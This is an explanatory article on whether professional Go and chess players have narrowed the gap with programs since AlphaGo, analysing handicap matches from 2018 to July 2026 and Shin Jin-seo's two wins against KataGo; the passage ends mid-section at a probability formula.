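# Have human players regained ground against Go and chess programs since AlphaGo?

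## What happened in 2016 and 2017, and what would count as a recovery?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none. People often cite these two matches as the point at which programs permanently overtook humans at Go. Since then, an amateur beat the program KataGo in 2023 by exploiting a flaw in its play, and the professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026 after starting with two extra stones on the board. Researchers have also measured a rise in the quality of professional games, and chess players have won some games against programs that start without a piece. Whether any of this counts as ground regained depends on which gap one means and how large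 it was in 2017.

### The game, and how a program chooses a move

Go originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Connected stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and removes it from the board. Each player tries to surround more of the board, called territory, than the other, and play stops when both players pass or one resigns. Because Black moves first, White receives extra points, called komi. Komi was 7.5 in the AlphaGo matches, and the half point prevents ties. If one player is clearly weaker, that player takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move, and komi is then usually reduced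 to half a point.

A program could in principle play perfectly by reading every line of play to the end, but Go and chess both have far too many lines for that. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. Chess programmers wrote formulas that score a position on material, king safety and other features, which let the search stop early. Nobody found formulas that worked for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the knowledge had to come from machine learning, at first from records of human games and later from games that a program played against itself.

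AlphaGo split the work between two neural networks, which are large adjustable functions that a training procedure fits to examples. The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it on some 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, after which its top choice matched the human move in 57% of new positions. The value network takes a position and returns an estimate of who will win. A tree search then combines the two. Starting from the position on the board, it runs a large number of simulations, and in each one it walks down the tree of possible moves, always taking the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

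$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions those tries reached. When the search reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the search updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the path. The 2016 version combined this evaluation with the result of a crude playout to the end of the game, but later versions dropped the playouts. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

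The policy network determines which moves the search explores first, and the evaluations guide it more as visits accumulate. But if the policy network gives the right move a tiny probability, or the value network misevaluates a whole type of position, the search may use up its computing budget without correcting the error.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a simpler design that merges the two networks into one and uses no human games. It starts from random play. Search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict each game's winner. The next searches then start from a better network. The trained network earned a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds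 of search per move. A reported win over a Go program therefore means little unless we know how much search the program used.

### The matches

DeepMind's landmark results run as follows, with the program's score first.

| Date | Match | Thinking time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, formal games | 1 hour each, then 30-second periods | 5–0 |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, informal games | 30-second periods only | 3–2 |
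| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | 2 hours each, then 60-second periods | 4–1 |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | AlphaGo Master v. professionals online | mostly 20- or 30-second periods | 60–0 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo Master v. Ke Jie | full-length games | 3–0 |
| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) v. the version that beat Lee | 2 hours each, then 60-second periods | 100–0 |
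| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) v. AlphaGo Master | 2 hours each, then 60-second periods | 89–11 |
| Published December 2017 | AlphaZero v. Stockfish, at chess | 1 minute per move | 28 wins, 72 draws |

Fan Hui was the European champion and a 2-dan professional, on a scale from one to nine. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. People rarely mention his two wins in the informal games, because both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. But the October 2015 version of AlphaGo still lost two of ten games to a player well below the world's best.

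Lee studied those games and expected to win easily, but he lost the first three. He won the fourth because AlphaGo responded badly to his 78th move, an unexpected play in a position that looked settled. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee called the program imperfect that day, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses. Later analysis with stronger programs suggests the move was weaker than its reputation. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after move 78 and lost because it failed to find the right reply. A year after the match, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* reported that Lee had attributed his win to weaknesses such as the program's poor response to surprises.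 In the same report, Hassabis said that DeepMind believed it had fixed the problem, but that there might be "many other new areas that it doesn't know". The amateur's wins in 2023 lend some support to that remark.

AlphaGo Master played a longer series online between the two famous matches. It appeared on the Tygem server under an anonymous account at the end of December 2016, moved to another server after thirty games, and beat professionals in about ten games a day until DeepMind acknowledged that the account was its own. It beat Ke Jie three times and Shin Jin-seo, then a 6-dan, once. The games were fast, which probably favours a program.

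In Wuzhen the following May, Ke Jie lost his first game against AlphaGo by half a point and resigned the other two. Half a point is the smallest possible margin, but it is poor evidence that the game was close, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo on wins and losses alone and did not reward it for winning by more points. Ke told reporters that AlphaGo's judgment of the game was "beyond our ability".

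DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition, and AlphaGo Zero never played a public match against a person, so its standing rests on its results against its predecessors. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history", and the 100–0 score, on four of Google's specialised chips against 48, makes that hard to dispute. Yet it mastered some basic ideas late in training, including ladders, the long capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons, so a program can evidently become very strong and learn far subtler ideas long before a simple one.

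The chess result in the last row of the table comes from a match between two programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how AlphaZero, which applies the AlphaGo Zero method to chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes, played against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program in the previous year's engine championship. A human opponent would not have tested AlphaZero, because chess programs had kept improving for two decades since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The December 2017 result was a landmark in how people build chess programs, but it did not change the balance between those programs and human players.

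### What a rating gap predicts

Elo ratings turn results like these into numbers. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For a gap of 200 points, 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and *E* comes to 0.76. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. At 800 points the result is 1/1.01, or 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one win in a hundred games where draws are impossible. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. (The formula printed in the 2016 AlphaGo paper has *e* in place of 10, which would make a 230-point gap worth 64%. The paper's own statement that 230 points correspond to 79% fits the version with 10.)

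Under the formula, Lee's score of one in five corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, but five games are very few. Two equal players would produce a 4–1 or 5–0 result in favour of a given side almost one time in five, and a 3–0 result one time in eight. Statistically, the two matches do not establish much, but the sixty online games do. If the professionals had had a one-in-twenty chance in each game, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points, they would have lost all sixty less than 5% of the time. So 510 points is a rough minimum for the program's lead in fast games over a field that ranged from 1-dan professionals to world champions.

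Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, makes a similar point about Ke Jie with a different argument. His defeat by AlphaGo Master does not by itself imply that Master was the better player, but AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games. If Master could beat Ke in even 11% of games, then Zero should beat him more than half the time. The argument is sound as long as rating gaps can be added together. An 89% win rate is a lead of about 363 Elo points and an 11% win rate is a deficit of the same size, so adding them puts Zero level with Ke.

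Rating gaps do not always add up, especially between people and programs. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in a group would not change any prediction about games within it. If people play only people and programs play only programs, each group has its own scale, and a human's 3,600 can't be compared with a program's. Only games between the groups can show how the two scales line up, and there have been few. In 2016 Silver and colleagues tied AlphaGo's scale to human ratings through one person, Fan Hui, whom they entered at 2,908 based on his published rating. In the AlphaGo Zero paper they also used the match with Lee because, they wrote, AlphaGo's ratings without human games are "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A program that learned by playing near-copies of itself may improve more against those copies than against an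 unfamiliar opponent. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 describes how it does against other programs at five seconds a move, so subtracting a professional's rating from it does not reliably forecast a match between them.

### Four meanings of recovery

Most people would take a recovery to mean that humans again win games without a handicap, by ordinary play, against a strong program using normal search. Lee's fourth game is the only public win of this kind against AlphaGo after 2015, and it depended on an error that DeepMind says it removed.

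A recovery could also mean that professionals need a smaller handicap than before. Handicap games are useful when professionals have no chance in even games. A match that ends 0–10 at two stones and 5–5 at three puts the gap at about three stones, while a string of even-game losses shows only a minimum gap. But stones do not convert into rating points at a fixed rate. In DeepMind's 2016 tournament, four handicap stones raised the rating of Crazy Stone, a strong commercial program, by about 600 points, that of Zen, which was slightly weaker, by 525, and that of Pachi, which was much weaker than either, by about 460. Stones seem to be worth more to stronger players, though three programs are thin evidence. Komi also affects how much a handicap is worth. Silver and colleagues left it at 7.5 in those games and estimated that four stones then amounted to three free moves, instead of three and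 a half under the usual handicap rules. DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee compares two programs, and for the reasons above it does not follow that Master could have given Lee three stones.

A player can also win by an exploit, which means steering a program into positions that it misjudges. Such a win is real and may come in an even game, but it does not show that the player is stronger in general. The Elo formula treats strength as a single number, and a single number cannot account for exploits. An amateur who beats a program this way has not overtaken the professionals, even if the program beats all of them. The win is a measure of the program's reliability.

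Finally, people might play better Go than they used to by some absolute standard, such as the number of mistakes per game, while the gap between them and the programs stays the same or grows. Suppose a professional starts at 3,600 points and gains 10 a year, while the best program starts at 4,000 and gains 40. The professional improves, but the gap grows by 30 points a year. These numbers are invented, and no common scale for people and programs exists.

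| Year | Player | Program | Gap | Player's expected wins in 100 even games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 400 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 3,650 | 4,200 | 550 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 700 | 1.7 |

The player has improved every year and by year 10 would beat their former self in 64 games out of 100, but their chance against the program has fallen from poor to almost none. If the program's rating had stayed at 4,000, the same ten years of work would have raised the player's expected wins from 9 to 15 in 100. Anyone claiming a recovery therefore has to specify whether the opponent is a fixed version from a past year or the strongest program at the time. AlphaGo no longer plays and can't be used to settle the question, so later players have measured themselves against KataGo and other programs that kept changing while the players practised.

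## Between 2017 and spring 2026, how large a handicap did professionals need?

No professional is known to have beaten a top program in an even game by ordinary play between Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017 and the spring of 2026, though few tried in public. The best-documented attempts date from January 2019, when HanDol, a program from South Korea's NHN, won every game against five of the country's leading players, according to The Korea Times' *Korean GO master faces Korean AI in his retirement match* (2019). South Korean television later put HanDol's rating at 4,500 and that of Shin Jin-seo, by then the world's top player, at 3,696. Under the Elo formula, that gap would give Shin about one win in a hundred. But in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, gennan objected that ratings from unspecified systems can't be compared, and another member could find no account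 of how the 4,500 was measured. The even game that Shin lost to HanDol on 23 January 2019 is more informative. Uberdude, a British amateur 4-dan in the same discussion, thought that HanDol had played solidly, waited for Shin's mistakes and made none as large.

Lee Sedol was not the only human to have defeated an AI system at Go, although the Korea Times article also called him that. Fan Hui won two informal games against AlphaGo in 2015, and Yeo Dong-eun (2019), in the South Korean outlet My Daily, quoted the professional Song Tae-gon as saying he had both won and lost online games against HanDol's first version. NHN released that version in December 2017, so Song's wins came after AlphaGo had retired. They are weak evidence that professionals could beat the strongest programs, because Song himself described a program with bugs and a weak endgame, and even the much improved HanDol of August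 2019 only came third in a contest between Go programs.

The even games were so one-sided that the gap can only be estimated from handicap games. Those games are spread over eight years, and the same number of stones did not always give the same advantage.

### What a stone is worth in points

Komi, the compensation for moving second, can be used to estimate how many points a stone is worth. If a fair komi is about 7 points, the player to move on an empty board is ahead by about 7. If that player passes, the opponent is ahead by about 7 instead. Passing at the start therefore loses about 14 points, which is the value of one full extra stone.

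Two handicap stones are worth less than two full stones, because Black would have played the first one anyway. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed for the newsletter Donkeyspace in August 2026, counts the advantage as one and a half passes. Black plays, White passes, Black plays again, and the game begins with White to move. White has given up one whole move and, since komi is only half a point, also gets almost nothing for having moved second. For *n* stones and a komi of *k* points, Black's head start is then roughly

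$$L \approx 14\left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - k$$

The formula correctly gives zero for an even game (*n* = 1, *k* = 7), and it gives 20.5 points for two stones with half a point of komi. Morse's figure for the two-stone handicap is 18 to 18.5, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) also gave 18.5 for the two-stone match Shin played against KataGo in July 2026. The formula therefore runs about two points high and is only good for rough comparisons.

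If White keeps the full 7.5 points of komi, the head start from two stones drops from about 18.5 points to 11.5, which is less than one free move. Each further stone adds about 14 points, so three stones without komi come to about 33 points, four to 47, five to 61 and six to 75.

Before AlphaGo, professionals estimated how many stones they would need against an opponent who never made a mistake. The best-known estimate is from Go Seigen (1914–2014), who dominated mid-twentieth-century Japanese Go. In *Code Name*, a forum member called pajaro, replying to xela (2026), recalled that against God, Go Seigen would be unsure of the result at two stones, fairly sure of winning at three, and willing to stake his life on the game at four. Pajaro gave no source, but another member also remembered professionals claiming that they would always win at three stones, or perhaps four.

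Results against programs can test such claims only indirectly, because no program plays perfectly. A professional who needs four stones against a program might be expected to need at least four against God, but only if God also tried to make the game difficult. Lantz's example is poker, where an unexploitable player wins less from a drunk tourist than a player who adjusts to the tourist's errors. Similarly, a Go player who only avoided losing points, and assumed the opponent would do the same, could in principle win fewer handicap games than a weaker player who set traps.

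### Fine Art at two stones

Fine Art, a program from the Chinese internet company Tencent, was the first to give professionals two stones in large numbers of games. It won a major computer tournament in 2017 and, according to Sixth Tone (2018), became the Chinese national team's official training program the following year. On 17 January 2018 it gave Ke Jie two stones on the Fox server and beat him in 77 moves, about half the usual length. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reported that Ke accepted that Fine Art was as strong as he was even with the handicap. In the week or so after an upgrade on 10 January, the program won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals.

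Thirty out of 34 is 88%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere between about 73% and 96%. Morse gives a similar figure for the years since. He puts Fine Art's rate on Fox at about 90% with two stones, perhaps slightly lower against the very best players and higher against average professionals. The games are casual, with one minute per move. When a professional wins, it is usually by half a point or a little more.

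Fine Art's 88% score when giving two stones corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points beyond the handicap. DeepMind's 2016 handicap games suggest that one free move is worth 150 to 200 points. At that rate, Fine Art would have had to give the professionals about two more stones, or about four in total, for an even match. The right handicap may have been closer to three, since stones seem to be worth more to stronger players. The estimate is crude, but losing nearly nine games in ten at two stones means the professionals needed a larger handicap.

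The komi is also uncertain. Morse equates the Fox handicap with 18 or 19 points, which implies that White received almost no komi. According to Yeo's preview of Lee Sedol's match with HanDol (2019), many professionals had played Fine Art with two stones while still giving 7.5 points of komi, and most lost. Perhaps the server changed its rules, or one of the two accounts is mistaken. If full komi applied in January 2018, Ke Jie had a head start of about 11.5 points and the result is less striking.

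The clearest professional success against Fine Art came ten months later. Li Qincheng, a Chinese 9-dan, won Tencent's tournament and on 21 November 2018 played an exhibition game against the program with two stones. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, described a convincing win in a messy, sprawling fight. He explained that the fight had a simple goal, keeping enough liberties to capture White's stones before White captured Black's, and that a strong human can read out such a problem. Fine Art had no quiet positions in which to use its better judgment and catch up gradually. John Fairbairn, a Go writer who replied to Uberdude, understood that Li had given 7.5 points of komi and that each side had two hours. If so, Li won with a smaller head start than the 18.5 points Morse ascribes to the Fox games, and with far more time to think. Uberdude warned against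 concluding much from one game. Even if Li's chance was only the 12% that professionals managed in January, he would win such a game about one time in eight.

### Lee Sedol against HanDol

Lee Sedol announced his retirement in November 2019, saying that he could not beat the programs. His farewell was a three-game match against HanDol in which each result set the next handicap. Lee would start with two stones, then play the next game on even terms if he won or take three stones if he lost. Yeo's preview called it the first match of this type between a professional and a program. Such matches had become rare among professionals because a handicap shows publicly who is weaker.

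He gave 7.5 points of komi in all three games. NHN had trained HanDol on the assumption that Black always gives komi under Chinese rules, and the organisers kept this setting regardless of the number of stones. The "two-stone" games therefore began with Black about 11.5 points ahead. Each player had two hours, then three one-minute periods.

Lee won the first game on 18 December in 92 moves. HanDol's estimate of its winning chances had risen from around 10% to nearly 30% when Lee played move 78, a counterattack on three white stones that were helping to surround his group. HanDol failed to account for Lee trapping the three stones in a net, a loose enclosure from which stones can't escape. It lost them, its estimate fell below 4%, and it resigned. The move number recalled Lee's famous move 78 against AlphaGo, but Lee rejected the comparison. He told reporters that any professional would have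 played the move against HanDol, and that he found it a bit deflating that the program had not predicted it.

HanDol's training seems a likelier cause of the blunder than lack of search. Lee suspected that NHN had used a modest computer, but according to Uberdude, HanDol ran about two million simulations on the move in question. South Korean television reported that HanDol had studied even games for three years and handicap games for two months, while NHN had earlier said that HanDol had not practised handicap Go at all. Programs built for even games also start handicap games with a very low estimated chance of winning. Uberdude had noted the year before that, with two stones and full komi, White's estimated chances were 0.4% according to ELF and 12% according to Leela Zero, both open programs modelled on AlphaGo Zero. These estimates assume that Black will play as well as the program does.

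HanDol won the even game on 19 December. For the third game, on 21 December, Lee again took two stones and gave 7.5 points. HanDol again misread the first corner fight. Its analysis wrongly showed that it could kill a black group, but this time it recovered, drew level by about move 100 and won after 181 moves (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match*, 2020). Lee said afterwards that some of his younger colleagues could probably have won that game and HanDol seemed weaker than certain Chinese programs.

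Lee won one of two games at two stones with full komi. I think this is only weak evidence that he needed little more than one free move, and Lee apparently thought so too, having won fewer than half of his practice games at the same handicap. He had also played no official game since July and had practised for only ten days.

### Nakane and GreenSpot

The later matches used more stones and weaker professionals. In early 2024 the Japanese professional Nakane Naoyuki played twelve games at 20 seconds a move against KataGo, the free open-source program whose development David Wu leads. As in Lee's match, the handicap changed with the results. *Besu poji besu way to go?* (2024), a forum thread that followed the series, recorded that Nakane won the fourth game with three stones when KataGo resigned on move 270, almost 20 points behind. Fairbairn later reported in the same thread that Nakane won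 the tenth game with five stones and the eleventh with four, so the last game was set at three stones.

Some of the missing results follow from the handicaps. If every win removed a stone and every loss added one, Nakane had two stones in game 5 and five in game 10, so he must have lost at least once at each of two, three and four stones. He therefore both won and lost at three and at four, and probably needed about four stones against KataGo at this speed. He might have needed fewer without the clock, and Fairbairn thought that Nakane often entertained his audience when he could have played to win. He stopped doing so in the eleventh game and won.

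xela used the Nakane games to predict that the next such event would start at three or four stones. This was the GreenSpot test in Seoul on 14 April 2026, and it is the only one of these matches whose organisers published the conditions in detail beforehand. GreenSpot is a test version of BlueSpot, a program whose developers have not identified themselves. Code Name: BlueSpot Operations' *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) set out the design. Seven different professionals would play one game each, and the handicap would move by one stone after every result. There was no komi. Each player had five minutes and then three periods of 30 seconds, and the program ran on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers. The organisers chose players ranked between about 313th and 446th in the world and kept their names secret. Every player received 2 million won,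 and the bonus for a win doubled with each stone fewer, from 1 million won at six stones to 8 million at three. A referee from the Korea Baduk Association checked the players and the computer.

The players won four games and lost three. By xela's count, they lost the one game at three stones on time, won the one at four, won one of three at five, and won both at six. Only one order of games fits both this tally and the one-stone rule: a loss at five, a win at six, a loss at five, a win at six, then wins at five and four, and finally the loss at three. A loss on time is weak evidence that three stones were too few. Four or five stones is a reasonable estimate for professionals of this rank, but each player played only one game, so a couple of unusually strong or weak players could have shifted it.

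The main event, a public series between BlueSpot and top-tier professionals, has apparently not taken place. Code Name: BlueSpot Operations' *10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (2026) announced it in January, again with an adjustable handicap, but no report of it had appeared by early October 2026. The organisers argue that self-play teaches a program to beat opponents like itself, and that handicap games against people require something else. A result against top players would have been a good test of that claim. The GreenSpot games don't show whether it is right, because nobody played KataGo under the same conditions.

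### Is there a trend?

The table puts the results side by side, with the player's score first. The head starts are the rough values derived above.

| Date | Player | Program and hardware | Stones | Komi | Head start in points | Time | Player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 January 2018 | Professionals on Fox, including Ke Jie | Fine Art, hardware unknown | 2 | 0.5 or 7.5 | 18.5 or 11.5 | about 1 minute a move | 4–30 |
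| 21 November 2018 | Li Qincheng | Fine Art, hardware unknown | 2 | probably 7.5 | 11.5 | 2 hours | 1–0 |
| 18 December 2019 | Lee Sedol | HanDol, about 2 million simulations on one move | 2 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 2 hours, then 3 × 1 minute | 1–0 |
| 19 December 2019 | Lee Sedol | HanDol | none | 7.5 | 0 | same | 0–1 |
| 21 December 2019 | Lee Sedol | HanDol | 2 | 7.5 | 11.5 | same | 0–1 |
| Early 2024 | Nakane Naoyuki | KataGo, hardware unknown | 3 to 5 in the reported games | unknown | 33 to 61 if none | 20 seconds a move | wins at 3, 4 and 5 |
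| 14 April 2026 | Seven professionals ranked about 313th–446th | GreenSpot, one RTX 4090 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 33, 47, 61, 75 | 5 minutes, then 3 × 30 seconds | 0–1, 1–0, 1–2, 2–0 |

From top to bottom, the handicaps rise from two stones to about five, but three other changes could each have raised the handicap that players needed even if the programs had not improved. First, the players get weaker. Ke Jie, Li and Lee were or had been among the best in the world, while hundreds of professionals ranked above the GreenSpot players. Second, the time limits fall from two hours to seconds, which probably hurts people more than programs. Third, the prizes changed. Morse thinks that professionals had never played a top program for serious money at a handicap before July 2026, although Li's exhibition may come close.

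The programs also improved, and no two rows use the same program at the same speed against comparable players. The closest to a controlled comparison is Fine Art's record on Fox, where it won 88% of its two-stone games in January 2018 and, by Morse's estimate, about 90% over the longer run. The difference is within the margin of error, but Tencent may have upgraded Fine Art between the two measurements, in which case professionals would have needed to improve to keep their results the same.

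Expert opinion changed more than the results did. In November 2019, Yeo reported a common view among Go professionals that the gap was two to three stones. By 2026, according to The Korea Times, some analysts thought that even a top player might need six. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan, was more favourable to the players, arguing after the July match that they would have struggled even at three stones without ten years of learning from programs. The games before that July don't show which view is right, because nobody of Shin's standing had played a long series at three or more stones with time to think.

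Practice at handicap Go may also account for part of the gap. Professionals almost never take stones from each other, and Lee had not played a formal two-stone game in 25 years until he played HanDol. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, Shin said he could not win a single two-stone game at first against a training program of about KataGo's strength, but began to win more often once he prepared for the match in earnest. He gave no numbers, but the player and the handicap stayed the same, and presumably the program did too. If so, a few months of specialised work can noticeably reduce the handicap a professional needs, without any change in the player's results against other people.

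## How did Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026?

After preparing for the match, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap in each game and gave KataGo half a point of komi. He lost the first game and won the other two, mainly by keeping them simple, sometimes deliberately giving up points to do so. It also helped that KataGo had little computing time and probably did not use the style its developer designed for handicap games.

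### The program and the conditions

KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, but its developer, the American computer scientist David Wu, trained it with far less computing power than comparable programs had needed. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, reported that a 19-day run on at most 28 graphics processors matched ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had trained on thousands. KataGo's run used roughly one-fiftieth as much computation. Volunteers have since donated computing time to continue the training.

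Earlier programs showed only their chance of winning, but KataGo also estimates the final margin in points. That made it popular with people who study Go, because players judge a position by counting points. The estimate also matters in handicap games. A program that calculates only its chance of winning has little basis for choosing a move when it starts 18 points behind, since almost every move appears to lose. KataGo can still rank a move that loses by 15 points above one that loses by 17, and can catch up gradually. Wu, writing as lightvector in the January 2020 forum thread *KataGo new run*, described the program as partly but not completely score-maximising.

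Shin had five hours per game, followed by a single 30-second period, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reported these limits and added that the online Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. None of the Korean match reports gives an exact visit count. Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that KataGo could reportedly weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If that means visits, it is far below the two million simulations HanDol ran on one move in 2019, but the figures are hard to compare because a better network needs fewer visits to find a good move.

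KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin could keep thinking during KataGo's 20 seconds. The second game lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes and had 290 moves, half of them KataGo's. At 20 seconds each, KataGo's 145 moves took at most 48 minutes, which leaves Shin about four hours, or 100 seconds a move. If KataGo had been allowed to calculate during Shin's turns, it could have searched for roughly 120 seconds per move instead of 20. The real benefit would have been smaller, because some of that search would have gone into replies that Shin didn't play.

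Shin chose a two-stone handicap because he thought an even game was hopeless and three stones would make him the favourite, according to Son, who covered the match for Korea JoongAng Daily. KataGo's estimate of this head start was 18.5 points. Shin told a press conference before the match that he had less than a 10% chance if a game turned into a fight and a 60 to 70% chance if he could reach the endgame, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. He received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car for winning two. Players usually stand to win much less when they test themselves against a program.

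### Game 1: an unfamiliar opening

White moves first in a handicap game, so KataGo's moves have odd numbers and Shin's have even ones. On move 3, KataGo approached Shin's stone in the upper right corner on a high line from three spaces away, which is farther than normal. According to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*, Hong Min-pyo, the South Korean national team's coach, who was commentating on television, said he had never seen the move in his life.

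Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point. But he told reporters that it also made a month of preparation useless, and he never managed to play the game he wanted. In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse said Shin took the surprise move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him and not simply look for the best moves, so he began too defensively. When that started to hurt him, he became too aggressive.

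Shin stayed ahead until the middle of the game, when his mistake at move 90 made the position roughly level. At move 102 he tried to surround and kill a large white group in the centre, but KataGo saved it easily and later captured five black stones in the lower right corner. Shin played on for more than 100 moves, including a last fight at the top of the board, and resigned after move 245, when he was 28.8 points behind and had 1 hour and 50 minutes left on his clock. The match rules allowed a player to resign only after two-thirds of the time had passed, and only if the player had lost a large group or was at least 30 points behind. This may be why he continued for so long in a lost position.

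The television broadcast had given Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. Such estimates assume that both sides play at the program's level, so reports that Shin "never fell below" some percentage in a later game don't give his actual chance of beating KataGo. All three games started at about 99%, and he lost one of them badly.

### Game 2: a memorised corner and a fight

Two days later, KataGo opened on the same point in the upper left corner, but Shin changed his reply. When KataGo then invaded the lower right corner, he steered the game into one of the longest joseki in Go, a complicated pattern called the flying knife. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he could have ended the sequence sooner but chose a more complex version. The players finished it in about five minutes. By then they had played 53 moves and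 settled around a quarter of the board.

Shin wanted a simple game, and he could choose a complicated joseki because he had already learned it from programs and had little to calculate. Human professionals still make mistakes in it against each other. KataGo's search has no information about what its opponent has memorised. It evaluates a sequence by the positions that can result, and a joseki is by definition roughly fair to both sides. A fair result over a quarter of the board helps the player who is ahead because it leaves less room for later mistakes.

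The memorised joseki may have saved Shin a large part of his winning margin. He won by 4.5 points, so he lost 14 of the 18.5 points he started with. About 26 of his 145 moves came from the joseki. If he lost nothing on those, he lost about 0.12 points on each of the other moves. If he had played 26 more moves of his own at that rate, he would have lost about three more points and won by only about one and a half. This is a rough estimate, because mistakes don't come at an even rate.

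In the centre, Shin had to choose between connecting his stones and cutting through a large white group. He had said before the match that he would avoid fighting as much as possible, but he chose to cut. He explained afterwards that he did so only because he had looked at the clock and seen that he had time to spare. Korea JoongAng Daily puts the cut at move 102. Kyunghyang Shinmun puts it at move 160, and International Business Times also places it after move 150. Move 160 seems more likely, especially since Shin's failed attack in the first game was also move 102, and someone may have mixed up the two.

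KataGo's counterattack briefly lowered Shin's estimated chance of winning to 89%. Moves 197 and 199 complicated the central fight, and Shin gave up three of his stones there in response, according to Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026). The sacrifice let him settle the position and finish the game safely. He admitted that at one point he thought he was going to lose.

### Game 3: no large fight

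KataGo began the third game on a different point in the upper left corner, and Shin spent 2 minutes and 25 seconds on his first reply. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun in *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* that he knew a reply that usually led to similar games and very good winning chances, but he wanted to try something new. He therefore relied less on memorised moves than in the second game. He did not know the opening that followed, but he liked his position at the end of it and then followed his original plan of playing quietly for territory.

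Around move 80, Shin built a large black framework that stretched from the top of the board into the centre, and he later turned much of it into territory. He counted the score repeatedly and avoided any large fight. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves and about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that his estimated winning chance never dropped below 99%, while The Korea Times gave the figure as 95%.

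The commentator Park Jung-sang said in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right corner to leave fewer variables in the game. Morse saw the same approach throughout the third game. He thought Shin made no plainly wrong moves and controlled most of the gradual decline in his lead.

### Why giving up points can help

Suppose a player is ahead by *L* points and expects to lose another *m* points before the end. The actual loss varies around *m* with a standard deviation of *s*. If the variation follows a bell curve, the player's chance of winning is

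$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-m}{s}\right)$$

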